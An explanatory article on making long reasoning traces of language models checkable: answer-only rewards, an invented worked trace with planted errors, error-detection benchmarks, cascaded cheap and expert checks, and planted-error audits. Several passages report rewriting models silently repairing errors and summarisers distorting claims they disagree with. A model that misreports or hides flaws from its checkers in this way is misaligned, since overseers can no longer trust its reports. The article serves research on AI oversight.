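# Restructuring long reasoning traces to make them checkable

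## What a long reasoning trace contains and why it is hard to check

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. This working, including any attempts the model later abandons, is its reasoning trace. Often a checker has to judge the trace. The checker may be a user deciding whether to trust the answer, a second model that scores the first, or a program that tests parts of the argument, and it is usually weaker or cheaper than the model that wrote the trace. Restructuring means rewriting a trace, or changing how a model writes, so that such a checker can judge it. The aim is legibility, which is how reliably a particular checker can tell correct from incorrect reasoning by reading a particular trace.

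The 1,236 reasoning traces that He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected for the DeltaBench benchmark in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* average 4,418 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the longest has 13,246. Length alone would be tolerable, but because of how developers train these models, the traces also don't run straight from premises to conclusion as a textbook proof does.

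### Training on final answers

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model produces many outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the simplest version the score depends only on how the output ends and how it is laid out. *AudioRSI* (2026), a paper on models that reason about sound, gives it as a formula, which in plain notation is

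R = A + λF

where A is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not, F is 1 if the output has the required format, and λ is a weight. A careful analysis and a lucky guess that end in the same answer earn the same score. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, the rewards came from fixed rules (does the answer match, does the code run, is the format right), and the model had no human-written reasoning to imitate.

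Such a reward does not depend on whether anyone can follow the text between question and answer. A model scores higher when a second attempt corrects a wrong first one or a check catches a mistake, but not when it deletes the failed attempt afterwards. One would therefore expect traces to fill up with attempts, repeats, reversals and checks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper, lists poor readability and language mixing among R1-Zero's problems, and the company added further training stages to fix them, including a reward for language consistency. These changes make a trace easier to read but do not make its argument any sounder.

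Human annotators reviewing the DeltaBench traces section by section judged 27% of the reasoning redundant and found that most of the models' attempts to reconsider earlier steps were not useful. He et al. had selected traces likely to contain errors, so these figures may not represent typical output. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that most of the erroneous steps in the traces it analysed are not used to derive the final answer, so a checker has to work out how the steps depend on each other before it can tell which errors matter.

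### A small trace in full

The invented trace below works through the problem of how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6. It is far shorter than a real trace, and its lines are numbered for reference.

1. 100 / 4 = 25, so there are 25 multiples of 4.
2. 6 × 16 = 96, so there are 16 multiples of 6.
3. 25 + 16 = 41.
4. But I have counted the numbers divisible by both twice. 4 × 6 = 24, so these are 24, 48, 72 and 96. That's 4 numbers.
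5. 41 − 4 = 37.
6. Wait, 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6, and it isn't on that list. I missed it.
7. Both numbers are even, so the least common multiple is half the product, 12.
8. 12 × 8 = 96, so there are 8 multiples of 12.
9. 41 − 8 = 33. The answer is 33.

The answer is right, but the trace contains two errors. Line 4 uses the product of 4 and 6 where the problem needs their least common multiple, and lines 6 to 9 correct this. Line 7 gives a false rule, that the least common multiple of two even numbers is half their product, and no later line corrects it. For 4 and 8, half the product is 16, but the least common multiple is 8. The correct rule divides the product by the greatest common divisor. For 4 and 6 that divisor is 2, so the false rule gives the right number.

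### Three questions a checker may ask

A checker may want to know whether the answer is right, whether the argument is sound, or whether the model relied on that argument to get the answer. In this trace, the answer is right but the argument is unsound, and it is impossible to tell from the text whether the model relied on it.

Researchers disagree about how often a right answer comes with an unsound argument. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that this was extremely rare on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. It suggests that a mathematics problem has so many possible answers that bad reasoning seldom reaches the right one. When models instead had to pick the better of two responses, a flawed justification accompanied the correct choice far more often (26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.24% for a small model built for the task). This seems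 right, but a model judged soundness on MATH-500 by comparing each solution with a reference solution. Such a comparison could miss a fault like the one in line 7, where the number matches the reference and only the reason is bad.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) studies solutions that jump to a correct answer after reasoning that does not lead there. The experimenters made models give only a final answer, without working, and checked whether the correct one was among the most probable candidates. It was there often enough to matter, especially for the problems with such jumps, and the paper attributes the jumps in significant part to memorised answers. Training on final answers then reinforces these jumps.

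That result also bears on whether the model relied on its written reasoning. If a model can produce 33 from memory, all nine lines could be sound and still have played no part in producing it. Restructuring can help a checker decide whether the argument is sound, and a sound argument is worth having wherever the answer came from. But restructuring changes only the text, so it can't show what went on inside the model.

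### What an answer check and a line-by-line check report

An answer check only compares 33 with the reference answer, and the two match. In training, the whole trace would receive full reward, including the false rule.

A line-by-line check should do better, but how much better depends on what it looks for. The simplest version tests the equations. Every equation in the trace is true, including 41 − 4 = 37, so this check finds neither error. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found that 67.1% of failed traces on school-level word problems contained no false equation. Many of them had a faulty plan. The paper's alternative is to treat the trace as a small program, change one quantity in the question, and compare the program's output with the model's answer to the changed question. Changing 6 to 8 would expose an error here, provided that the program keeps line 7 as a rule instead of storing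 the number 12. The rule gives 25 + 12 − 6 = 31, but the true count is 25, since every multiple of 8 is also a multiple of 4.

Another version looks for the first wrong step and treats everything after it as suspect. Process reward models, which are trained to score each step, commonly learn from data labelled on that assumption. Such a checker correctly flags line 4 but may then reject the whole solution, which is a false alarm if the aim was to check the final answer. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these models on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the solutions contained mistakes that the model that wrote them had then corrected. The best of the three recognised 98% of the error-free solutions as correct and 88% of the corrected ones. For the other two, the share fell from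 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%.

Yang and colleagues propose two labelling rules to deal with this. Under error propagation, a step that builds on a wrong step is also wrong. Under error cessation, a step that corrects the mistake, or starts afresh without error, counts as right. These rules correctly label lines 4 and 5 wrong and line 6 right. Line 7 is still hard to label because 12 is the least common multiple of 4 and 6, but this doesn't follow from both numbers being even, so the label depends on whether the checker tests the claim or the inference.

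A wrong step can look fine given what came before it and become visible only through its consequences, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*. In line 4, for example, the multiples of 24 look plausible until the number 12 turns up two lines later. Their method therefore tests whether the earlier text supports each step and whether that step can support the next one. On an arithmetic task whose depth they could set, a method that checks steps only against earlier text scored 99.4% at the smallest size and 46.6% at the largest. Their two-way method fell from 98.4% to 56.5%, so the second test helps with deep chains, but the score still drops sharply. The second test would not catch the rule in line 7, because its consequences are all correct. The only way to catch it is to notice that the reason given for it is insufficient, and such gaps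 are easy to miss. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of reasoning about images, omissions were the errors that both human readers and models found hardest to detect.

### What people find difficult

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) gave nine experienced users of reasoning models, aged 21 to 31, an online survey about one trace that contained errors. The participants had to understand the trace, identify the wrong steps and say what had caused the errors. They then rated how difficult this was and described how they had done it.

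Many of the nine readers found the trace too long, repetitive and badly organised to understand as a whole. Several could not connect premises to conclusions where the model had corrected itself, branched or revised earlier text. One complained of abrupt jumps between steps. They also read in different ways. One began with the plan and asked whether it was reasonable, another went to the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for errors where the model kept repeating itself. To verify a step, they searched the web or relied on what they knew. A sample of nine people and one trace is too small to show how common these problems are, but the complaints fit the structure of the text. Even in our small trace, the reader has to remember 37 for one line and then discard it. A real trace may contain dozens of such numbers, and many users never see them because several large providers show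 a summary in place of the raw trace.

Chen and colleagues then built a tool, ReasonDiag, which marks suspected errors and draws the links between steps. Sixteen people used it on two traces in sessions of about 50 minutes. One participant, a mathematics student, followed the links back from the wrong answer of a 97-step trace to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit and failed to reduce it. Another found a baseball statistic that the model had first recalled with "I'm not sure" and later treated as settled without new evidence. The participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. They were less happy with its densely crossing lines, and they still had to think hard to find the cause of a logical error. The study included no session with plain text for comparison, so the ratings show that people liked the tool but give little evidence of how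 much it helped.

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-controlled study, in which 18 participants used two structured displays of traces as well as the raw text. With the displays, they understood the model's reasoning more accurately and reported less effort. This is decent evidence that structure helps people follow a trace, but the study measured comprehension, and a reader can understand a mistaken step and still believe it.

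### What models find

Using another model to check the trace introduces new errors. On DeltaBench, the best model that He and colleagues tried, GPT-4-turbo, found 57.2% of the faulty sections (its recall), and only 37.4% of the sections it flagged were faulty (its precision). Its average F1, which combines the two measures, was 40.8%. The general-purpose models did worse as traces grew longer. They were best at spotting calculation errors and generally worst at spotting errors of strategy.

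Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do better. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningLens*, planted errors in 130 long traces and had a set of models look for them inside a tool that reads the trace piece by piece. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached an overall F1 of 82.3%. That score includes needless repetition and unsafe content, which the model nearly always caught, but its recall for logical errors was 48.2%. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the gain over DeltaBench is not a reliable measure of progress.

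Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 check 13 of the DeltaBench traces for errors, sentence by sentence, and compared its judgments with new human labels that included errors later corrected in the trace. With one prompt, its recall was 0.658 and its precision 0.432, but with another, adapted from DeltaBench's own, recall dropped to 0.041. How well a model appears to find errors therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

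Even tidy text is hard to check. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, on finished proofs. The model accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, nearly all because it was too strict. Humans can do the checking instead, but this is slow. Labelling the steps for *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of hard mathematics, took over 500 hours.

### The order of work

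Making a trace checkable starts with choosing a unit to check. The unit can be a step, which makes a single move in the argument, or a claim, which is a statement that can be true or false by itself. This choice determines which errors a checker can detect. For example, the claim in line 7 that "the least common multiple of 4 and 6 is 12" is true, but the step is bad because the reason given is wrong, so checking the claim alone would miss the error.

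The next steps are to restructure the trace into those units and then check it. The check's recall, precision and false alarms should be measured on traces with known errors. The restructured text then needs an audit against the original for preservation, the degree to which it keeps the trace's content, including its errors. A rewriting model could easily turn line 7 into "the greatest common divisor is 2, so the least common multiple is 24 / 2 = 12". Every checker would pass that line because it is correct. But the argument is the rewriter's, and the model that wrote the trace may well apply its own rule to 4 and 8 the next time.

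## Measuring what restructuring costs and what it saves

Restructuring is worthwhile if a checker makes better decisions with the new text than with the old. Researchers can test this by running the same checker on the same solutions before and after restructuring and recording six quantities each time. In the table, the solver is the model that finds the answer.

| Quantity | Meaning | How to measure it |
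|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, a | Share of problems the solver gets right | Compare final answers with an answer key |
| Wrong solutions caught, r | Share of wrong solutions the checker rejects | Run the checker on solutions known to be wrong |
| False alarms, f | Share of right solutions the checker rejects | Run the checker on solutions known to be right |
| Preservation | Share of known errors still present after rewriting | Plant errors and look for them afterwards |
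| Tokens | Text that models read and write to restructure and check a solution | Count per solution, including failed attempts |
| Human minutes | Time people spend reading, deciding and dealing with rejections | Time a sample of solutions, including rejected ones |

Here, a solution is right if its final answer is right. The small trace about multiples of 4 and 6 therefore counts as right, and a checker that rejects it because of the false rule in line 7 raises a false alarm. If the aim were to find sound arguments, that rejection would be correct, so it's important to settle the definition before counting. The labels apply to the solver's original solution, not to the rewritten text. If a rewriting model repairs a wrong solution and the checker accepts the repaired version, the checker has missed an error, because the answer being judged is still the solver's.

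### Wrong answers among those accepted

A user mostly wants to know how often an accepted answer is wrong. Out of all solutions, a share a is right, and the checker accepts 1 − f of those. The other 1 − a are wrong, and the checker lets 1 − r of those through. The share of wrong answers among those accepted is therefore

(1 − a)(1 − r) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − r)]

where the denominator is the share of all solutions that the checker accepts. The table works this out for four cases with invented numbers. The translator in the last two is a second model that rewrites the solver's reasoning for the checker.

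| Invented case | a | r | f | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw traces | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 82% | 12.2% |
| Solver trained to write legibly | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 61% | 6.6% |
| Translator that keeps every error | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 78% | 2.6% |
| Translator that removes the flaw from 30% of wrong solutions | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 83% | 8.9% |

With raw traces, the checker accepts 72 right answers and 10 wrong ones out of every 100. Training the solver to write legibly lowers its accuracy by 20 points in this example, which the section on training for a weaker checker will show is realistic. The checker then accepts 57 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Users get 6 fewer wrong answers but also 15 fewer right ones, and rejections rise from 18 to 39. If someone spends ten minutes on each rejected solution, the total rises from 180 to 390 minutes per 100 problems.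 Whether this is a good trade depends on how much damage a wrong answer does. A translator avoids this trade-off because it leaves the solver unchanged.

But a translator can also remove the flaw from a wrong solution, which is why preservation needs to be measured. In the last row, only 70% of wrong solutions still contain their flaw after translation. The checker catches 90% of those, or 63% of all wrong solutions (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63), assuming it accepts all the repaired ones. The share of wrong answers is more than triple that in the row above. The acceptance rate also rises, so a team that tracked only acceptances would think the system had improved.

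The same formula can be rewritten to give the odds that an accepted answer is right. These odds are the product of a/(1 − a), which depends only on the solver, and (1 − f)/(1 − r), which depends only on the checker. The checker's factor is 1.8 for the raw traces and 9.5 for the legible ones.

A checker can catch most wrong solutions and still have a small factor if it also rejects many correct ones. *Detection Is Not Enough* measured this for the test described earlier, which changes one quantity in the question. The test caught 83.6% of the wrong traces but also rejected 45.5% of the correct ones, so an acceptance multiplied the odds that a trace was correct by only 3.3. That raised the chance that a trace was correct from 31.6% to 60.6%. These rates also imply that a fifth of the rejected traces were correct.

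*VeryTrace* (2026), which converts traces into a structured form that a program can compile, reports much better rates from a small test on school-level word problems. Its checker caught 90.3% of wrong solutions and rejected 11.4% of right ones, making it about 9 times as likely to accept a right solution as a wrong one. The share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on the solver's accuracy, so a share measured with one solver is a poor guide to the share with another. At these rates, 2.7% of accepted answers would be wrong with a solver at 80% accuracy, and 19% with the 31.6% solver above. The checker might well do worse in the second case, because harder problems tend to produce subtler errors.

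Small samples add a lot of uncertainty. If 100 wrong solutions give r = 0.90, the true value could easily be between 0.84 and 0.96. In the third row of the table, the share of wrong answers could then be anywhere from 1% to 4%.

A strong checker model may ignore the restructured text, solve the problem again and compare answers, in which case the restructuring saved nothing. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) compares checkers for AI agents (models that carry out tasks using tools). On criteria about how the agent had worked, a checker that couldn't see the agent's trace still reached an F1 of 0.90, and one that could search the trace scored 0.07 higher. A simple control is to give the checker only the problem and the final answer, since any errors it catches that way are not a benefit of restructuring.

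### How false alarms add up

Most restructuring methods divide a solution into units and reject the whole if any unit fails. If the checker wrongly rejects each sound unit with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it rejects a sound solution of n units with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 2% per unit, it would reject about 33% of sound solutions with 20 units, and 86% of those with 97, the number of steps in the trace that the mathematics student worked through with ReasonDiag. To keep wrongful rejections to 5% of sound 20-unit solutions, the checker can wrongly reject only about one sound unit in 400.

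In real checkers, a small rate of false alarms per step becomes a larger rate per proof, though the false alarms may not be independent. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates students' linear algebra proofs, step by step, into Lean, a formal language whose proofs a program can check. The tool wrongly rejected 40 of the 1,020 correct steps that it had translated faithfully (4%). But it marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs (20%) as containing an error, and another 4 as incomplete. The proofs in the study averaged about eight steps, so if mistakes were independent, the tool would be expected to find false errors in about 29% of correct proofs. With only 56 proofs, the difference could be chance. False alarms could also cluster in certain proofs, because the tool often failed on valid steps from an uncommon strategy. A solver that takes an unusual route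 would then get a disproportionate share of them.

Running a second check on each flagged unit reduces false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 2% of sound units and the two checks are independent, both will wrongly flag only 0.04%, and fewer than 1% of sound 20-unit solutions will fail. Requiring both checks to agree also lets more real errors through. If each check catches 90% of errors, both will catch only 81%. Two runs of the same model on the same text will often make the same mistake, so the actual reduction in false alarms is smaller.

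False alarms also make r look better than it is. If a checker wrongly flags each sound unit 2% of the time, it will raise at least one false alarm in 32% of wrong solutions with one bad unit and 19 sound ones, and so reject them even if it never recognises a real error. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* deals with this by planting faults and subtracting the false alarm rate on clean versions from the detection rate on faulty ones, so a checker that rejects at random scores zero. Recording whether the checker flagged the right unit is also useful, because an alarm in the wrong place sends the reader to the wrong part of the argument.

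### The planted-error audit

None of these measurements can be trusted if restructuring removes the errors from the text. Researchers can test for this by planting errors at known locations and checking what the rewriting does to them.

1. Take traces that have passed a careful check. Copy each one, plant a single error in the copy, and record where it is and what kind it is.
2. Confirm that the planted text is really wrong and that nothing else has changed.
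3. Restructure the clean and the faulty version with the same settings, without mentioning the errors.
4. For each planted error, record whether it survived, whether the original content came back, or whether neither is recognisable.
5. Compare each restructured text with its source in both directions.

Step 2 needs two different tests. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, used a script to compare 2,637 edited inputs with their originals, character by character, and found exactly one changed span in each. This shows that nothing else changed, but not that the change made the text wrong. A rule that alters numbers may turn "17 is odd" into "13 is odd", an example that Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, give of a planted error that isn't one. For their main benchmark they therefore had a language model, GPT-5.2,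 write the errors. A panel of three models judged 97.8% of them effective. The panel included GPT-5.2 itself, but human annotators agreed with its verdicts on 95.9% of a sample. Models that plant errors can also add some of their own, as happened in 3.3% of the chains in *Critical or Compliant?*

It also matters whether the error carries through to the answer. If we change only line 8 of the small trace, to "there are 9 multiples of 12", the last line still subtracts 8, so the error is easy to notice and undo. Changing the last line as well, to "41 − 9 = 32", makes the error more like a natural mistake. A good audit should include both kinds of error.

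The rewrite and the source have to be compared in both directions. The first check is to look in the source for each statement in the rewrite. If the rewriter replaces line 7 with the correct rule, as in the earlier example, this check shows that the source never mentions a greatest common divisor. But if the rewriter writes only "the least common multiple is 12", the check finds nothing, because everything in the rewrite is in the source. Noticing that the false rule is gone requires looking in the rewrite for each statement in the source.

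Some omissions are legitimate. A method that keeps only the final argument should drop line 4, which contains an error that is corrected later in the trace, but it must keep line 7, because the answer depends on it. If no such rule is written down before the audit, the auditor will tend to excuse whatever the rewriter left out.

The comparison can run automatically as part of the rewriting. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), a model compares the rewritten proof with the original and lists the discrepancies. The rewriter then uses that list to try again, up to a total of three attempts. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) instead translates the formal version back and checks whether the two agree. If they don't, the method identifies which translation step failed and repairs only that step. Such a test is of little use if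 the model that translates back is given the original, because it may copy from it. Guo and colleagues withheld the original in their tool, and students who compared the back-translation with what they had written recognised 83% of the steps that experts judged unfaithful. These loops use extra tokens. A checking model that is too similar to the rewriter may also overlook a repair the rewriter made, so planted errors are still needed to test the loop itself.

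### Rewriters that repair errors unasked

The silent repair in the invented example is quite realistic. Gui and colleagues changed single numbers and symbols in written proofs and had seven models translate the proofs into Lean. In one edited proof, for example, "2x = 14" would become "2x = 16", and a faithful translation should contain 16. On a set of competition-style problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original number in 95.9% of the outputs in which the change could be traced. Five of the seven models, including Gemini, kept an average of 6.3% of the number and symbol changes. Two systems built for translating proofs kept 41.8% and 26.1%.

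The experimenters also deleted the justification for a step while leaving its conclusion in place. The models usually filled in the missing reasoning. The smallest model seemed to preserve the gap more often than the others, in 42.6% of traceable cases on the competition problems, but about two thirds of its apparently faithful outputs across the test left the proof blank. An audit should count blank outputs separately so that it doesn't mistake them for faithful ones.

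These prompts asked for Lean code that compiles and didn't ask the models to keep errors, so the instructions may be part of the problem. But instructions alone don't seem to be enough. LeanSide's translator was explicitly told to preserve what the student meant, even when it was wrong, yet it mistranslated 22 of 117 wrong steps, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases, a small slip such as a missing transpose stopped the code from compiling, and the translator removed the slip as it revised the code until it compiled. For a checker, the rate that matters is the one for wrong steps, about 19%. The average over all steps is only 3 or 4% because most steps are correct.

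Cornish and colleagues found the same conflict between good translation and faithful translation in a much larger set of 12,784 mathematical steps, each paired with a version containing a planted error. They counted an error as repaired if a program could prove the formal version of the flawed step. Among four models fine-tuned for translation, the one that handled valid steps best was also the most likely to repair invalid ones on the three harder problem sets. General-purpose models repaired fewer errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most faithful overall.

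That is hard to reconcile with the 95.9% above, where the same model undid nearly every edit. The difference is probably due to context. Gui and colleagues gave the model a whole theorem and proof, from which it could easily reconstruct the right number, while Cornish and colleagues gave it a single step and the earlier steps it depended on. The two studies also score faithfulness differently, so this is only a guess. If it is correct, a rewriter given one step at a time will preserve more errors than one given the whole solution.

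This also happens outside formal languages. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the main claim matched models' beliefs, and asked models to summarise them. Every model reported the claims that contradicted its beliefs less faithfully, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Many of the claims concerned health, science or social bias, on which models have strong safety training. The gap was smaller for false facts and false mathematics, which are closer to what a reasoning trace contains. When open-weight models answered a question from the document instead of summarising it, the average gap was 30.6 points for the safety topics and 9.5 points for facts and mathematics, though the smaller gap is still large enough to matter.

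In one set of tests, an instruction to be faithful improved the typical model by 8.8 points but made five of fifteen worse. One of the five got worse partly because the instruction banned any added judgment. That model had been reporting false claims accurately and adding a separate disclaimer, and without the disclaimer it went back to changing the claims. It therefore seems sensible to let a rewriter note its disagreement in a separate field, where the checker can see both the error and the objection.

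Readers are unlikely to catch these repairs on their own, because a repaired step passes and people are least likely to read the steps that pass. Students who used LeanSide looked closely at steps the tool had marked as faulty but didn't always check its reading of the steps that had passed.

### When a cheap check should hand over to an expensive one

Even a good checker will be unsure about some solutions, and someone has to decide which ones an expert should review. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) models this as a choice between three actions. A cheap check gives each solution a score w between 0 and 1, and the system then accepts the solution, rejects it, or passes it to an expensive check, such as a human expert, whose verdict the paper treats as the truth.

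Suppose first that the score is calibrated, which means that 90% of the solutions scoring 0.9 are right, and so on. Let an expensive check cost 1, accepting a wrong solution cost K, and rejecting a right one cost L. At a score of w, accepting has an expected cost of K(1 − w) and rejecting has an expected cost of Lw. The best policy takes whichever is the smallest of

1, K(1 − w) and Lw

This gives two thresholds. With hypothetical penalties of K = 20 and L = 5, the system should accept above 0.95, reject below 0.20, and run the expensive check in between. If the penalties for mistakes are small, say K = L = 1.5, either accepting or rejecting is always better than running the expensive check.

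Calibration alone doesn't make a first check useful. If 80% of solutions are right, a check that gives every solution 0.80 is perfectly calibrated, but with the figures above, every solution would still go to the expert. The check must also be sharp, meaning that its scores are often close to 0 or 1. A restructuring method meant to save human minutes should improve sharpness. Making the checker's average score a little more accurate won't save much if most scores stay in the middle.

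In practice, scores are rarely well calibrated and nobody knows the right thresholds in advance, so Kiyani and colleagues propose an algorithm that learns the thresholds during use. The operator limits the share of wrong solutions the system may accept and the share of right solutions it may reject. These limits correspond to 1 − r and f for the quick and thorough checks combined, so they can be used directly in the acceptance formula. With a = 0.80 and both limits at 15%, 4.2% of accepted answers would be wrong.

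The thresholds change only when the expert checks a solution. If at most 15% of wrong solutions may be accepted, the accept threshold rises by 0.85 of a unit whenever the expert finds a wrong solution that scored above it, and falls by 0.15 of a unit whenever the expert finds one that scored below it. The increases and decreases balance when 15% of wrong solutions score above the threshold. The reject threshold follows the same logic for right solutions.

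The system must also send the expert a few random solutions that it would otherwise accept or reject outright. Without these spot checks, it could accept nearly everything without detecting its mistakes. Because such cases are rarely checked, the update weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. With this correction, the error rates stay within the limits plus a margin, with high probability, whatever problems arrive and however poor the initial check is. The margin shrinks as cases accumulate and grows if spot checks are rare.

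Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles, where the system checked each digit as the model proposed it. Using the strong check on every digit solved 44.2% of the puzzles and took 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. With both limits at 1%, the algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, 46% fewer. With both limits at 10%, it solved 39.0% with 1.24. The weak check alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark, the weak check's scores were less decisive and the saving was smaller. The algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 when every candidate got one.

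The limits hold only on average over all cases, because the decision depends on the score and not on the problem. A system could meet a 5% limit overall while accepting far more than 5% of the wrong solutions in a difficult subject. Anyone using it on a mix of subjects should measure the errors for each subject separately.

Silent repair is especially dangerous here. If the rewriting hides the flaw in a wrong solution, the solution will probably get a high score and the system will accept it, so only a random spot check can find the mistake. The expert doing that check has to look at the solver's original trace or test the answer independently. An expert who reads only the repaired version will accept it too, and the algorithm will record the mistake as a success.

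## Splitting a trace into steps and claims

The mildest form of restructuring leaves the words of a trace alone and adds marks to them. A model or a person divides the text into steps, labels what each step does and records which earlier steps it uses. Silent repairs are easy to rule out here, because a script can confirm that the pieces still add up to the original text. But a wrong label or a missing link can hide an error just as well as a rewrite can. The procedure has five parts:

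1. Choose the unit, such as a sentence, a paragraph or a change of purpose.
2. Label what each unit does (plans, calculates, doubts, concludes).
3. Link each unit to the earlier units it uses.
4. Follow the links back from the final answer, keep every unit they reach and set the rest aside.
5. Check each remaining step against its premises, which are the units it links to, and show the checker nothing else except the problem.

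The idea behind part 5 is older than today's reasoning models. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) had models write solutions in a format called Natural Program, which makes the premises of each step explicit. A model then checked each step separately, given only that step's premises, so that unrelated text could not affect the check. This works if the solver follows the format, but reasoning models normally don't, so someone has to add the structure afterwards.

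### How large a step should be

A unit that is too large can mix correct reasoning with errors. Line 4 of the small trace contains a correct observation, that some numbers in line 3 were counted twice, which is the reason for the subtraction in line 9. It also contains an error, exposed in line 6, that those numbers are the multiples of 24. If line 4 is a single unit, removing it also removes the reason for the subtraction, but keeping it leaves an abandoned error in the argument. It has to be split into two units, 4a for the double counting and 4b for the multiples of 24.

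Splitting at paragraphs or cue words often produces units of this kind. *LCoT-GV* (Jaulmes and Alam, 2026) splits traces at frequent words such as "So", "Actually", "Let's" and "Wait", because these tend to mark a new move. This takes little compute and needs no language model. But if "Wait" were the only cue in the small trace, lines 1 to 5 would form one unit containing two correct counts, a correct sum and a wrong answer, so a single verdict on that unit would not be much use.

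Units can also be too small. Line 7 reads "Both numbers are even, so the least common multiple is half the product, 12." Splitting it at the first comma gives two true statements about 4 and 6, but the second doesn't follow from the first. A checker that judges each statement separately will miss this error unless it also checks the inference between them. Smaller units also mean more verdicts per solution, and so more false alarms.

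*ReasoningFlow* sensibly treats each sentence as one unit unless its parts serve different purposes, in which case it splits the sentence in two. "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" contains a result and a plan, so it splits at the comma before "but". A conclusion followed by its reason ("this is wrong, because ...") stays whole, as does a block of equations. However, the prompt separates a general fact from a calculation based on it, so adding a rule that keeps a reason and its result together would be safer for line 7.

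Models do not split traces reliably. When the researchers asked one to divide a whole trace, some pieces did not match the original text and others ran to more than 10,000 characters. They instead used a rule to split the trace into paragraphs, had the model divide each paragraph, and aligned the pieces with the original. The model's boundaries still differed from human ones, usually because it split a sentence that the humans left whole. In the cases the researchers examined, these differences rarely changed the structure of the argument.

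### Labelling the steps and linking them

*ReasoningFlow* has eight labels for what a step does: planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection and conclusion. A ninth label covers the problem text. Fourteen kinds of link connect earlier steps to later ones. The most common kind connects a premise to its result. Others connect a plan to the step that carries it out, a statement to a doubt about it, or a statement to a later one that contradicts it.

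The labels matter because only some sentences can be wrong. "Let me check this another way" makes no claim, yet process reward models score it like any other step. Planning and reflection sentences made up between 24% and 51% of the errors that such models flagged in these traces. Assumptions also need separate treatment because in a proof by contradiction the writer assumes something false on purpose, and a checker without the label would report it as a mistake.

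Applied to the small trace, the scheme gives the following result. The "Uses" column lists only premises.

| Step | What it does | Uses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts 25 multiples of 4 | Problem | Kept |
| 2 | Counts 16 multiples of 6 | Problem | Kept |
| 3 | Adds them to get 41 | 1, 2 | Kept |
| 4a | Notices the double counting | 3 | Kept |
| 4b | Takes the overlap to be the 4 multiples of 24 | 4a | Abandoned |
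| 5 | Subtracts 4 to get 37 | 3, 4a, 4b | Abandoned |
| 6 | Finds that 12 is missing, which contradicts 4b | Problem, 4b | Set aside |
| 7 | Gets 12 from the false rule | Problem | Kept |
| 8 | Counts 8 multiples of 12 | 7 | Kept |
| 9 | Subtracts 8 to get 33 | 3, 4a, 8 | Kept |

Line 6 is correct and explains why the model tried again, but the final argument doesn't depend on it. Once line 6 has been used to mark 4b as abandoned, a checker of the final argument can ignore it. The false rule in line 7 stays because the answer depends on it.

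Trained annotators can apply the scheme consistently. On 31 traces, pairs of them reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89 for labels and 0.92 for links, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best models matched the human labels well, with an F1 of 0.865, but did worse on links, with an F1 of 0.646. When a person instead corrected a model's finished annotation, the link score was 0.869. But people tend to leave plausible links alone, so 0.646 is probably the better guide.

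This annotation is also expensive. Across the 1,260 annotated traces, each step needed its own query to find its links, which took about 950,000 input tokens and two dollars per trace, far more than it costs to write one. A reader who only wants to remove the planning and reflection sentences can stop after labelling and avoid most of the expense.

### What counts as a premise

A checker will reject good steps if it sees too few premises, but showing it too many means it has to read the whole trace again. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a step's premises so that the step can be verified from them alone, and can't be verified if any one of them is removed. The premises of line 9 are the sum of 41, the reason for subtracting and the count of 8. The line "41 − 4 = 37" is not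 a premise, because line 9 can be verified without it.

A model can find a step's premises by reading the whole solution up to that step and listing them all together, or by looking at each earlier step separately and answering yes or no. Listing them together worked better. With GPT-4o-mini, the F1 on incorrect solutions was 78% for the list and 68% for the separate questions, and on solutions with planted errors it was 79% and 55%. Listing also takes far fewer questions, since a 97-step trace needs only 96 lists but has 4,656 pairs of steps to ask about.

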